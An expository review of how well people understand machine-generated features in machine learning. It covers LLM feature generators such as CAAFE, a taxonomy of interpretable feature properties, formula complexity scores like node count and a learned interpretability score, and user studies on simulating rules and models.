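# Measuring how well people understand machine-generated features

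## Generated features and what there is to understand about them

In machine learning, a feature is a quantity that a program computes for each case and gives to a predictive model. In a table of patients, age and blood pressure are features. Data scientists used to design most features by hand, which took time and some knowledge of the subject. Software now does much of this work by combining table columns into new ones and extracting attributes from text. Neural networks also form internal features that nobody specified.

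These generated features reach people who did not design them. A doctor or a social worker may see a list of the features that pushed a prediction up or down, and the list helps only if they understand the entries. To measure that understanding, some researchers calculate the complexity of a formula, some ask people to rate a name or a description, and some trace a feature back to its source data and to concepts that experts already use. These approaches share no scale, and papers often use the word "interpretable" for all of them.

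### Three kinds of generated feature

The easiest generated features to write down are formulas over the columns of a table. Body mass index is a familiar example of such a formula. It is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a person who weighs 80 kg and is 2 m tall has an index of 80 / 2² = 20. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet devised it in the nineteenth century, but programs that search for useful combinations of columns produce similar formulas. A generated feature with an explicit recipe like this is called an engineered feature.

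A large language model (LLM) can also generate a feature by reading text. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, had an LLM read the abstracts of research papers and rate the methodological rigor of each as low, medium or high. Their prompt defined rigor as the soundness of the logic presented in the abstract and asked for the rating alone. The result is a column with three possible values. The feature has no formula and is defined by the prompt and the model used, in this case Llama 2.

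Neural networks form features during training that nobody assigned to them. A unit inside a language model, for example, is a number that rises and falls as the network processes text. One unit might rise on the names of months and stay near zero elsewhere. Researchers know such a feature only by when it activates and what it changes. The same is true of the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split another network's activity into separate parts. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a study of how the format of a description affects understanding, recruited 24 experts and chose 12 features from the early, middle and late layers of a language model. It presents each feature as the text passages that activate it most, alongside written descriptions.

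### What a reader may see of a feature

A person trying to understand a feature can look at its computation, its name, a written explanation, and example values. For body mass index, the computation is weight divided by height squared, the name is "BMI", the explanation might be a sentence on why heavier people of a given height more often have diabetes, and the example values are numbers such as 20 or 31. A unit in a neural network usually has no name beyond an index number, and its computation involves too many learned weights for anyone to read. Example passages are then the main evidence, and someone has to write the explanation afterwards.

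The four can disagree in ways that are easy to miss. Nourbakhsh, Alcaraz and Schommer (2025), in *Feature Generation Using LLMs*, describe body mass index in passing as "the ratio of weight to height". Body mass index is weight divided by height squared, so the description is wrong even though it sounds right. A person of 80 kg and 2 m and a person of 64 kg and 1.6 m both have a weight-to-height ratio of 40, but their body mass indices are 20 and 25, and 25 is the usual threshold for overweight.

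Names can mislead more badly. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) includes a feature that an LLM proposed for health survey data and named MULTI_AXIS_RISK_COMPOSITE. The code multiplies age by the number of conditions a person has out of high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease. For smokers, it divides the result by their body mass index plus two. It then multiplies by a term that grows with fruit, vegetables and exercise, and divides by one that grows with heavy drinking and with going without a doctor because of the cost. Suppose two people are the same age and both have high blood pressure but neither of the other conditions. One eats fruit and vegetables, exercises, and neither smokes nor drinks heavily. The other smokes, drinks heavily, has a body mass index of 30, and doesn't exercise or eat fruit or vegetables.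 The healthier person's "risk" is 256 times higher. A predictive model can still use this feature because it learns from the data whether high values mean more or less risk, but a person who sees only the name will assume they mean more.

When an LLM reads attributes from text, there is often a gap between an attribute's name and what the LLM saw. Balek and colleagues also had an LLM rate abstracts for novelty, and they point out that rewording an abstract to stress what is new could raise its rating without making the research any newer.

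Each way of measuring understanding covers only part of this. A complexity score is based only on the computation. A rating of semantic transparency measures how well the intended reader can understand what a feature is from its name or description alone. Linking a feature to its source columns requires the computation, while linking it to a medical or financial concept often starts from the name. MULTI_AXIS_RISK_COMPOSITE would score badly on most of these measures, but body mass index labelled "x12" would have a simple formula and an opaque name.

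### How LLM feature generators work

*Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) set the pattern for current systems with CAAFE (Context-Aware Automated Feature Engineering). The user supplies a table and a description of its subject. The program builds a prompt from that description, the column names, the data types, the share of missing values and ten random rows. The LLM answers in a fixed format: a name and description for one new column, a comment headed "Usefulness", a few sample values of the columns it draws on, and the Python code. The program runs the code, trains a classifier with the new column, and compares its accuracy and ROC AUC (a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones) with the previous scores. It keeps the column if the average change over ten random validation splits is above zero. It repeats this process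 for ten rounds.

For example, CAAFE produced a column named "fever_and_rhinorrhea" from data about children with sore throats. It equals 1 when a child has a temperature of at least 38 °C and a runny nose. According to the comment, these are two of the most common symptoms of respiratory infections, and the feature captures whether they occur together. Runny nose is zero in all three sample cases printed with the code, so they include no example where the feature equals 1.

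With GPT-4 as the LLM, CAAFE raised the mean ROC AUC over 14 datasets from 0.798 to 0.822. About three quarters of that gain came from a single dataset of tic-tac-toe positions. When Hollmann and colleagues hid the column names and dataset description from the LLM, the mean fell to 0.800, so the method depends heavily on that text.

The validation test covers only the code. The LLM writes the comment before anyone knows whether the feature helps, and no step in the loop compares the comment with the code. Hollmann and colleagues warn that explanations may look logical "even though they may not be grounded in reality". Such explanations lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what a feature does.

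Many systems have followed. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs of 15 systems, including CAAFE, and found that eight add a feature only if it lowers the validation loss. Its benchmark measures predictive accuracy, token cost and reliability of execution, but not human understanding. The systems still commonly prompt the LLM for a justification. *FAMOSE* (2026) has the LLM explain why a new feature should help to determine, for instance, whether someone has diabetes, and Li and colleagues request a name, an explanation, the reasoning, the code and the expected benefit as separate fields.

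Some generators push towards features that are harder to read. *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) keeps a pool of feature-writing programs and puts the best-scoring ones in the next round's prompt as examples. It also explicitly prompts the LLM for complex features, because LLMs tend to propose simple ones.

*Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering* (Luo, Bäck and van Stein, November 2026) describes a system that adds a second kind of feedback. The system calculates how much each generated feature contributes to the fitted model's predictions and returns a report to the LLM that labels each one "keep", "refine" or "replace". The report also lists pairs of columns that seem to act together. On heart disease data, one resulting program contained (220 − Age − MaxHR) × Oldpeak. A cardiologist could make sense of this, because 220 minus age is a common rule of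 thumb for maximum heart rate, so the bracket gives the patient's shortfall from it, and Oldpeak is a reading from the exercise electrocardiogram. The same program contained Cholesterol × MaxHR / 10000, which has no such interpretation. The LLM added it after the report suggested combining those two columns, so any medical rationale for the product would leave out its origin.

The number of features also varies a lot. The best programs in these experiments added a median of 3 columns when GPT-3.5 wrote them and 46 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Only about 3 of the 46 each accounted for at least 5% of the total contribution to the predictions. A looser rule, which keeps the columns that carry 80% of the added features' contribution, gives a median of 17.5. By either rule, a reader who tries to understand all 46 will spend much of the effort on columns that contribute little to the predictions.

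For text, Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, run a similar loop with two LLMs. A strong model proposes about 90 definitions at a time, each with a name, a list of allowed values and a description, and a cheaper model labels every row. One definition, "sem_review_depth", sorts book reviews by how much actual content they have, from "very_detailed" to "barely_substantive". The description is also an instruction, since the cheaper model receives it along with the text. A reader who has the description therefore knows part of how the feature was computed, but still has to trust that the cheaper model followed it.

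### Properties that make a feature interpretable

People can fail to understand features that other people made. The best-known case comes from child welfare. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who screen reports of possible child abuse and decide which to investigate. A linear regression, about the easiest type of model to explain, gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. It used more than 400 features that people had chosen by hand and worded in plain language, but the screeners were still confused. One feature was worded "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to them unrelated to abuse. One expert saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a risk score and could not imagine why that would be protective.

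*Sibyl* (2021), an earlier study by Zytek, Liu, Vaithianathan and Veeramachaneni, reports the original fieldwork. Three teams of screeners each decided seven to nine cases in a simulated review session, and all three had reservations about using the model. Zytek and colleagues also ran a series of formal user studies, in which screeners saw how much each feature had contributed to the risk score. They found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from details of the model or the type of explanation. Their 2022 paper gives examples of this finding but no figures.

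From this project and four others, in education, cybersecurity, healthcare and satellite monitoring, they drew up a taxonomy. Three of its properties concern the model's needs, such as whether a feature is predictive. The other seven bear on people:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readers can tell what the words or codes refer to | "Age" is readable, "x12" is not |
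| Human-worded | The wording is the most natural one for these readers | Screeners preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | It refers to a real-world quantity that readers can reason about | Age may qualify, the logarithm of humidity may not |
| Meaningful | Readers have reason to believe that it relates to the prediction target | A parent's missing date of birth did not qualify, for risk of abuse |
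| Abstract concept | It combines several columns, usually by an expert's formula, into an idea that readers already use | "Participation" in an online course, from hours of video watched and homework attempts |
| Trackable | Readers can link a value to the raw data behind it | A mean heart rate shown next to the recorded heart-rate signal |
| Simulatable | Readers know enough to recompute the value from raw data | "Test grade over time" fails, since it could be a slope or a difference |

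A human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable one is always trackable, but the properties otherwise vary separately. For example, body mass index is readable and understandable to a doctor, and meaningful for predicting diabetes. It is one of eight measurements in a public diabetes dataset that Hollmann and colleagues used. The dataset gives the formula for the index but doesn't include weight or height, so a reader cannot trace or recompute its values.

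Which properties matter depends on the reader. Developers can usually work with features in whatever form the model takes them, but people who make decisions with a model often cannot. For example, income is easier to think about as $50,000 than as a normalized value of 0.67, according to MIT's *Interpretability in Data-Centric ML*, a lecture that draws on the taxonomy. Security analysts in one of the five projects preferred the raw network logs to any feature computed from them. Making a feature easier to understand can also hide what the model uses. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer who folds race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", so that a model predicting reoffending appears not to use race.

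### How often researchers define or test interpretability

The taxonomy lists what to look for but supplies no scales, and Zytek and colleagues found few in the literature. They searched 19 leading conferences and journals and found 106 papers from 2015 onwards that mentioned machine learning and interpretable features, or a synonym. Of these, 49 claimed to produce interpretable features. Only 30 of the 106 gave even a brief definition or measure of feature interpretability. Seven of the 30 counted a feature as interpretable if people had selected or engineered it or a similar feature, a definition that the confusing child-welfare features meet.

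Only one paper quantified the interpretability of features through a user study. In it, Yadav and colleagues tested simulatability by giving 35 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the definition and formula of each feature and asking them to calculate its value on new data. Someone could pass this test for body mass index by applying the formula correctly, without knowing what a value of 31 means for a patient.

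Later counts cover explainable AI as a whole, including work on features. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports finding some form of human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examines 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 11% included user studies, 11% formally defined the goal, and 77% proposed a new method. An LLM classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. The two figures for human evaluation differ partly because the larger search looked for it only in the 253 papers that used terms such as "user experiment", so it will have missed some. The smaller search left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

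## How complexity scores are computed

A program calculates a complexity score from a feature's formula alone, without human participants, so it can score thousands of candidates while a search is running. Most of these scores come from symbolic regression, a technique that searches for a formula to fit data and tries to keep both the error and the formula small. The scores suit engineered features because these have a formula to measure. For units in neural networks, some researchers instead score the complexity of the written label.

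### Counting the parts of a formula

To count parts consistently, programs store a formula as a tree. Each operation is a node with branches to its inputs, and the variables and constants sit at the ends of the branches as leaves. Body mass index, written as weight / (height × height), gives this tree:

```
        ÷
      /   \
 weight    ×
          /  \
    height    height
```

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) defines six measures on such trees. The paper's models first detect familiar concepts in an input, such as an animal's stripes or paws, and then combine these concepts using a formula.

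| Measure | How to calculate it | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | Count every operation, variable and constant, including repeats | 5 |
| Depth | Count the steps from the top node to the farthest leaf | 2 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | For each node, count that node and everything below it, then add up the counts | 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 |
| Distinct variables | Count each variable once | 2 |
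| Operations | Count the nodes that are not leaves | 2 |
| Weighted node count | As node count, but functions such as sine, exponential and logarithm count as 2 | 5 |

The sum of subtree sizes penalizes nesting, because a deeply buried leaf belongs to many subtrees. For example, the sum of four columns can be written as ((a + b) + c) + d or as (a + b) + (c + d). Both forms have seven nodes, but the first has a depth of 3 and a subtree sum of 19, while the second has a depth of 2 and a subtree sum of 17.

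With larger formulas, which model counts as simpler can depend on the measure. On a dataset of animal images, one of De Santis and colleagues' models used linear formulas and another used formulas from symbolic regression, with nearly equal accuracy (97.6% and 97.1%). The second had fewer nodes (about 8,300 against 12,800) but a larger subtree sum (about 53,500 against 34,100), because its formulas were more deeply nested.

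Node count is the most common complexity measure. It is the default in PySR, a popular symbolic regression program, and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) specifies that every node counts equally, whatever it contains. The formulas 2x + 3 and x²/y therefore get similar scores, as *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) points out, although only the first is a straight line. *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) similarly criticizes node count and the subtree sum for reflecting only the shape of the tree, though they are quick to calculate. It proposes a measure that works up the tree and scores each type of function differently.

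Other researchers add weights by hand. *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (2026), which searches for short rules for reordering stock, uses this score:

complexity = nodes + depth + 2 × fitted parameters + 1.5 × nonlinear operators

A fitted parameter is a constant that the program tunes to the data, and the nonlinear operators include minimum, maximum and absolute value. Depth is the number of levels, so a single leaf has depth 1 and body mass index has depth 3. Body mass index would score 5 + 3 = 8, or 9.5 if the code guards the division against a height of zero, because a guarded division counts as a nonlinear operator. The extra weights reflect the work of tuning a rule as well as its structure, and are not based on readers' performance.

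### The same feature in different notations

All these scores depend on how a formula is written, and people can write the same quantity in several ways. Body mass index in pounds and inches needs a conversion factor of about 703, which adds a constant and a multiplication and raises the node count from five to seven. Written as weight / height², the index has five nodes if the exponent counts as a leaf and four if the program treats squaring as a single operation.

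Some researchers adjust for this. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) sets the operator weights by hand to try to give x³ and (x·x)·x the same complexity score. *AutoSINDy* (2026) multiplies out every bracket before counting operations, because PySR tends to return factored formulas, which would otherwise look simpler than the output of competing methods.

Multiplying out the brackets makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the score may then not reflect the complexity of the formula a person reads. The heart disease feature (220 − Age − MaxHR) × Oldpeak has three operations as written, but five when multiplied out to 220 × Oldpeak − Age × Oldpeak − MaxHR × Oldpeak. The longer version also no longer contains the expression 220 − Age − MaxHR, which a cardiologist could recognize.

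LLM generators complicate scoring further because they write code. *MOT-SR* (2026), a system in which LLMs search for scientific equations, counts the nodes in Python's syntax tree for each candidate equation. This is fast, but it measures Python syntax as well as mathematics. In a formula tree, sin(x) has two nodes and x + y has three. In Python's tree, np.sin(x) has more nodes than x + y because it also includes nodes for looking up the function and calling it. Column lookups add nodes too. In current versions of Python, `weight/(height*height)` parses into 12 nodes, or 21 if each column is looked up in a table, as in `df['weight']`. Coding style alone can therefore give two generators different scores for the same feature.

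### A score learned from people's answers

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) replaced hand-picked weights with weights fitted to people's performance. They generated 1,000 random formulas from four variables, a few constants and eight operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots, sine and cosine. They used the formulas to build an online quiz with two kinds of multiple-choice question.

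Half the questions tested simulatability. One example asks for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is very close to −1, so the answer is −41. Other simulatability questions asked people to pick the right graph. The other half tested decomposability, which is whether a person can understand a formula part by part, by asking how a formula behaves as one variable changes. For 5 × √sin(x − 3.14), with x between −1 and 1, the correct answer is that the function is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative for part of that interval.

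Each person answered eight quiz questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The 334 respondents came from the researchers' own institutes, a mathematics forum on Reddit, and Twitter, and gave 2,672 answers in total. Virgolin and colleagues did not analyze experts and beginners separately, because the sample was small and unevenly spread across levels of expertise.

They then described every formula by four counts:

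- ℓ is the size: variables, constants and operations together, which is the node count.
- n_o is the number of operations.
- n_nao is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sine.
- n_naoc is the number of consecutive compositions of non-arithmetic operations, as when a square root is applied directly to a sine.

Virgolin and colleagues grouped answers about formulas with the same four counts, then dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, leaving 73. Each group's label was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence (rescaled to run from 0 to 1). If 90% of the answers were right and the average confidence was 0.85, the label would be 0.765, or 76.5%.

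This label is flawed because it multiplies average accuracy by average confidence, so a confident wrong answer lowers one but raises the other. Suppose half of a group's answers were correct with no confidence and half were wrong with full confidence. The label would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although no answer was both correct and confident.

A linear model fitted to the 73 labels gave the final score:

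score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

A higher score means a formula is easier to understand. An arithmetic operation that introduces another variable or constant adds two nodes and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Wrapping part of a formula in a cosine lowers it by 4.1 points, and by another 4.5 if the cosine directly encloses another non-arithmetic function. A single variable with no operations scores 78.9, the maximum.

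To test the model, Virgolin and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to 72 groups and predicted the one left out. With rarer label values weighted more heavily, the four counts accounted for a little over half of the variation between groups (cross-validated R² = 0.545), and the mean weighted absolute error was 26%. Much of the variation was unexplained even though pooling the answers had already averaged out many of the differences between individual people. A gap of a few points between two formulas is therefore weak evidence of which one people will handle better.

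Virgolin and colleagues ran symbolic regression on 13 datasets, once with the learned score as the measure of simplicity and once with node count. Among the most accurate formulas, those found with the learned score had significantly lower test error on nine datasets. Formulas found with the learned score were often slightly longer but had fewer non-arithmetic operations. The researchers inspected them and judged them "arguably more interpretable", but did not test them on a new group of people.

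*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo et al., 2021), a follow-up, replaced the single score for everyone with an estimate learned for each person. While a search was running, participants repeatedly saw two formulas and picked the one they found more interpretable, and a small neural network learned their individual preferences. In experiments with 61 people, the estimates could differ greatly between people, and participants tended to prefer the formulas found this way to those found with a general score.

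### Scoring body mass index and some other features

Body mass index written as weight / (height × height) has five nodes and two operations, both arithmetic. Its learned score is 79.1 − 1.0 − 1.0 = 77.1, less than two points below the maximum. The same calculation works for other features:

| Feature | ℓ | n_o | n_nao | n_naoc | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight / (height × height) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
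| weight / height², if a power is non-arithmetic | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73.7 |
| weight / (age × age) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Cholesterol × MaxHR / 10000 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| (220 − Age − MaxHR) × Oldpeak | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.2 |

The second row depends on whether powers count as arithmetic. The 2020 paper lists them among the quiz's operations but does not specify this. If they do count, the score is 77.1 in either notation. The last count is also uncertain, because Virgolin and colleagues later described it as the maximum length of a run of non-arithmetic operations. If a single power is a run of length 1, the score drops to 69.2. Body mass index can therefore score 77.1, 73.7 or 69.2, even though its value for each patient stays the same. If powers are non-arithmetic, squaring a height also lowers the score as much as taking its cosine, though few readers would find the two equally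 hard.

The other rows show that the score has little to do with what a formula means. Weight divided by the square of age has no established use, yet it gets the same score as body mass index. The product of cholesterol and maximum heart rate, which has no medical interpretation, scores slightly higher than the formula that a cardiologist could explain. The quiz could not have detected this difference because its variables had names like x₁ and x₂. It measured how well people handle formulas as mathematics when they don't know what the quantities refer to.

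### What LLM generators produce

Before LLMs, people usually worried that automatic generators made features too complicated. In *Measuring Structural Complexity of GP Models for Feature Engineering over the Generations*, Batista, Pindur and colleagues (2024) studied M3GP, a program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection. Its test performance peaked early, but the formulas kept growing with little or no further benefit. A complexity score can help detect such growth, and Batista and colleagues recommend using several scores together.

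LLMs can instead produce too many simple features. In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 27 datasets. For each new feature, the LLM chose one operator from a list of 21 and applied it to one or two columns. Ten of the operators were simple, such as addition, division and logarithm. Most of the complex ones grouped the rows first. For example, "GroupByThenMean" could give each person the average income in their region.

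The researchers used OpenFE as a stand-in for the best choices. OpenFE is a program without an LLM that generates all the combinations its operators allow and keeps the most promising. It used a wide range of operators, and the most common, which ranks values within groups, made up 13% of its features. GPT-4o-mini used multiplication for 32% of its features, and five operators, including the four basic arithmetic ones, accounted for 94%. Gemini used division most often, at 27%. The two smaller models both used GroupByThenMean most often, so the tendency to use simple operators was mainly limited to the two larger models.

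When Küken and colleagues replaced the operators' names with numbers, the models chose much more evenly and no longer preferred simple operators. They concluded that the preference came from the content of the prompt, not the order of the list. GPT-4o, a larger model they tested on four datasets, also favored simple operators. All of these models are at least two years old, and the size of the preference may differ in current ones.

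The preference for simple operators coincided with worse predictions. Adding GPT-4o-mini's features lowered the ROC AUC by an average of 0.5%, and Gemini's lowered it by 1.2%, even though the procedure kept only features that had helped in validation. Features from the two smaller models raised it by about 0.2%, and OpenFE's raised it by 0.6%. The experiment does not prove that simple operators caused the losses. On the datasets with the largest changes, Küken and colleagues found no operator or type of operator that might explain them.

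When features aren't limited to one operator, LLMs build longer formulas from the same simple parts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues let Llama 3.1 write any Python expression. The features had between 2 and 50 operators each, with averages typically between 4 and 7. The most common operators were addition, division and multiplication, partly because the prompt mentioned Python's mathematics libraries. Without that hint, the model tended to write expressions with true-or-false results.

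A rule in *Scalable Neural Symbolic Regression using Control Variables* (2023) converts these figures into tree sizes. The number of nodes is twice the number of two-input operators, plus the number of one-input operators, plus one. If all the operators take two inputs, features with 4 to 7 operators have 9 to 15 nodes. If the operators are also all arithmetic, the learned score falls from 75.3 with 4 operators to 72.6 with 7, not far below the score for body mass index. A feature with 50 two-input operators would have 101 nodes. In their searches, Virgolin and colleagues banned trees of more than 100 nodes because they thought nobody could interpret them.

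An LLM that mostly generates simple arithmetic features will therefore get good complexity scores almost automatically. The sum or product of any two columns has three nodes and a learned score of 78.0, whether the columns are price and quantity or age and postcode. A grouped average also has three nodes, but if it counts as non-arithmetic, its learned score is 74.6, even when the average income in a region is exactly the right feature for the prediction. The score doesn't depend on the subject, the data or the prediction target, so a generator that multiplied columns at random would score as well as one that chose them with expert knowledge.

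## Whether simpler features are easier for people to use

Researchers often assume that people find simpler formulas easier to use, and complexity scores rest on this assumption. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) reviews work on discovering equations from data and reports that most researchers equate interpretability with sparsity, which roughly means having few terms. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, caution that even fairly small formulas can be hard for experts without a strong mathematical background. They use an LLM to explain formulas in words but leave testing these explanations on people to future work.

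"Easier to use" can mean that people work faster, make fewer mistakes, or are more willing to accept what they read. A change that helps with one of these may do nothing for the others. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, draw a related distinction between three properties of a model:

- Comprehensibility: people make few mistakes when they apply the model to new cases. This is simulatability, measured by counting errors.
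- Justifiability: the model fits what people already know. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is easy to apply but hard to justify.
- Plausibility: people are likely to accept the model. In an earlier study by Paulheim, people gave low ratings to a rule that predicted a high quality of life in cities with at least 22 companies where someone had made a record. They preferred a rule that simply required many events to take place there, although both are easy to apply and neither contradicts common knowledge.

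Most experiments on these questions used rules or whole models, so their results may not fully carry over to single features.

### Calculating a feature by hand

The most direct test of a feature's simulatability is to have people calculate its value from a definition. Yadav, Rahmattalabi and colleagues (2017), in *Explanations Systems for Influential Maximizations Algorithms*, tested 20 features of social networks this way. They wanted to explain the choices of HEALER, a program that picks which homeless youth in a network can best spread awareness of HIV.

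Each definition came with a worked example. Of the 35 crowdworkers, only the 21 who passed a validation game counted towards the results. To get a feature's weight, the researchers subtracted from one the distance between the workers' answers and the correct values. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the answers would have to shift to match. The paper gives rescaled weights for five features:

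| Feature | What it measures about a person | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of direct connections | 1.0 |
| Closeness centrality | How few steps away everyone else is | 0.71 |
| PageRank | Connections, with links to well-connected people counting for more | 0.28 |
| Clustering coefficient | How many of their contacts know each other | 0.25 |
| Betweenness centrality | How often they lie on the shortest path between two others | 0.0 |

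The weight of 0 marks the hardest feature and does not mean that every answer was wrong. The two extremes reflect how much work each feature takes. People can find a degree by counting lines on a diagram, but to find one person's betweenness in a network of 20 people, the size used in the rest of the study, they would have to consider the shortest paths between 171 pairs.

Yadav and colleagues assumed that features are more interpretable when they are easier to calculate, but this is not always true. A person with high betweenness links people who otherwise have little contact, and a social worker could use that idea without calculating betweenness. Most people also understand a grouped average, such as the average income in a region, but they can't calculate it without the incomes of everyone who lives there.

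The researchers scored a whole decision tree by averaging the weights of the features it used. They say that trees with fewer features score higher, but averaging doesn't guarantee that. For example, adding degree to a tree that uses only betweenness would raise its score from 0 to 0.5.

They also tested explanations built from these trees. Workers picked two people in a network, read why HEALER's choice was better, and then revised their own choice. One kind of explanation named a single feature and the value it should have, such as a degree above 9. After reading it, 36% of workers made a choice that met the condition, compared with about 24% of those who saw no explanation. Another kind listed every feature along the tree's path, and only 4.6% followed it correctly. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a longer explanation has more conditions to meet. Workers also rated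 the longer explanations less interpretable, at 4.8 out of 10 compared with 6.0 for the shorter ones.

### Speed and accuracy with rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much different kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand to resemble the output of a learning program. The rules described fictional aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In half of the experiments they gave an alien's food preferences, and in the other half they gave its medical treatments. Participants did three tasks:

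- Simulation: use the rules and some facts about the alien to choose a suitable food or drug.
- Verification: decide whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the answer would change if one of the facts changed.

The researchers varied the size of the rule set, the number of new concepts in it, and how often its conditions were repeated. They tested each of these with both food and medicine, for a total of six experiments. They recruited 150 people per experiment, 900 in total, and kept 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the tasks reasonably well.

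A new concept was a combination of conditions that could recur in several rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by the same group, gives the example of an alien that is "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing. The rules could either define "windy" on a separate line and use the name, or write out "checking the news or coughing" each time.

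The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly. The two figures come from the two settings, with the smaller first.

| Change | Extra seconds per question |
|---|---|
| One more new concept | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| One more line | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 and 2.4 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 and 1.9 |
| Defining concepts by name instead of writing them out | 7.9 and 13 |

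Concepts and names had statistically significant effects in both settings, lines and output terms in only one, and repetition in neither. The gap between six seconds for a concept and one second for a line may partly reflect the design, because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Narayanan and colleagues, who used only the verification task and slightly different rule sets, also found that new concepts and extra lines slowed people down much more than repetition did.

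No form of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, and Lage and colleagues think people therefore coped with harder rules by taking longer. In pilot studies, people made many more mistakes when they had to answer quickly. A doctor with two minutes per patient might therefore make mistakes with complicated features instead of taking longer over them.

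The task had a clearer effect on accuracy than the rules did. People made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions and took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. The same may be true of features. Working out a patient's body mass index takes one calculation, but working out whether losing 5 kg would bring it below 25 takes a second calculation and a comparison.

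After each question, participants rated how hard the rules were to use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Going from two lines to ten raised the rating by about 0.4 points. The ratings mostly followed the response times, but this may not be true for other readers. Crowdworkers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they have a reason to dislike rules that take longer to use.

### Names for new concepts

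Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, since a reader has to find the definition of "windy" and then return to the rule. Composite features could have the same problem. Someone who sees MULTI_AXIS_RISK_COMPOSITE in a list has to look up a long definition to understand the name, and a list of its source columns might be quicker to read.

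The result probably doesn't apply to names that readers already know. Nobody could have known what the arbitrary label "windy" meant, but a doctor doesn't need to look up "body mass index". Lage and colleagues did not test familiar concepts. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment by Schmid and others in which people answered questions about a family tree using logical definitions of relations such as "grandfather". People were not consistently faster when the relations had meaningful names than when they had meaningless ones.

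Formula-based complexity scores do not account for whether the reader knows what a column name means. Replacing a formula with a single named column reduces the node count to one either way.

### The number of features in a model

A model can also be hard to use because it has many features, even if each is simple. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some had a model that used only two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had one that used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, the researchers showed the model's weights to some people and hid them from others. Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight features of each one, and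 the same rounded predictions.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately, while those who could see all eight weights guessed least accurately, worse even than people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results.

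Being able to simulate the model did not make people rely on it more. People who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were on typical apartments. In the first experiment, they did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

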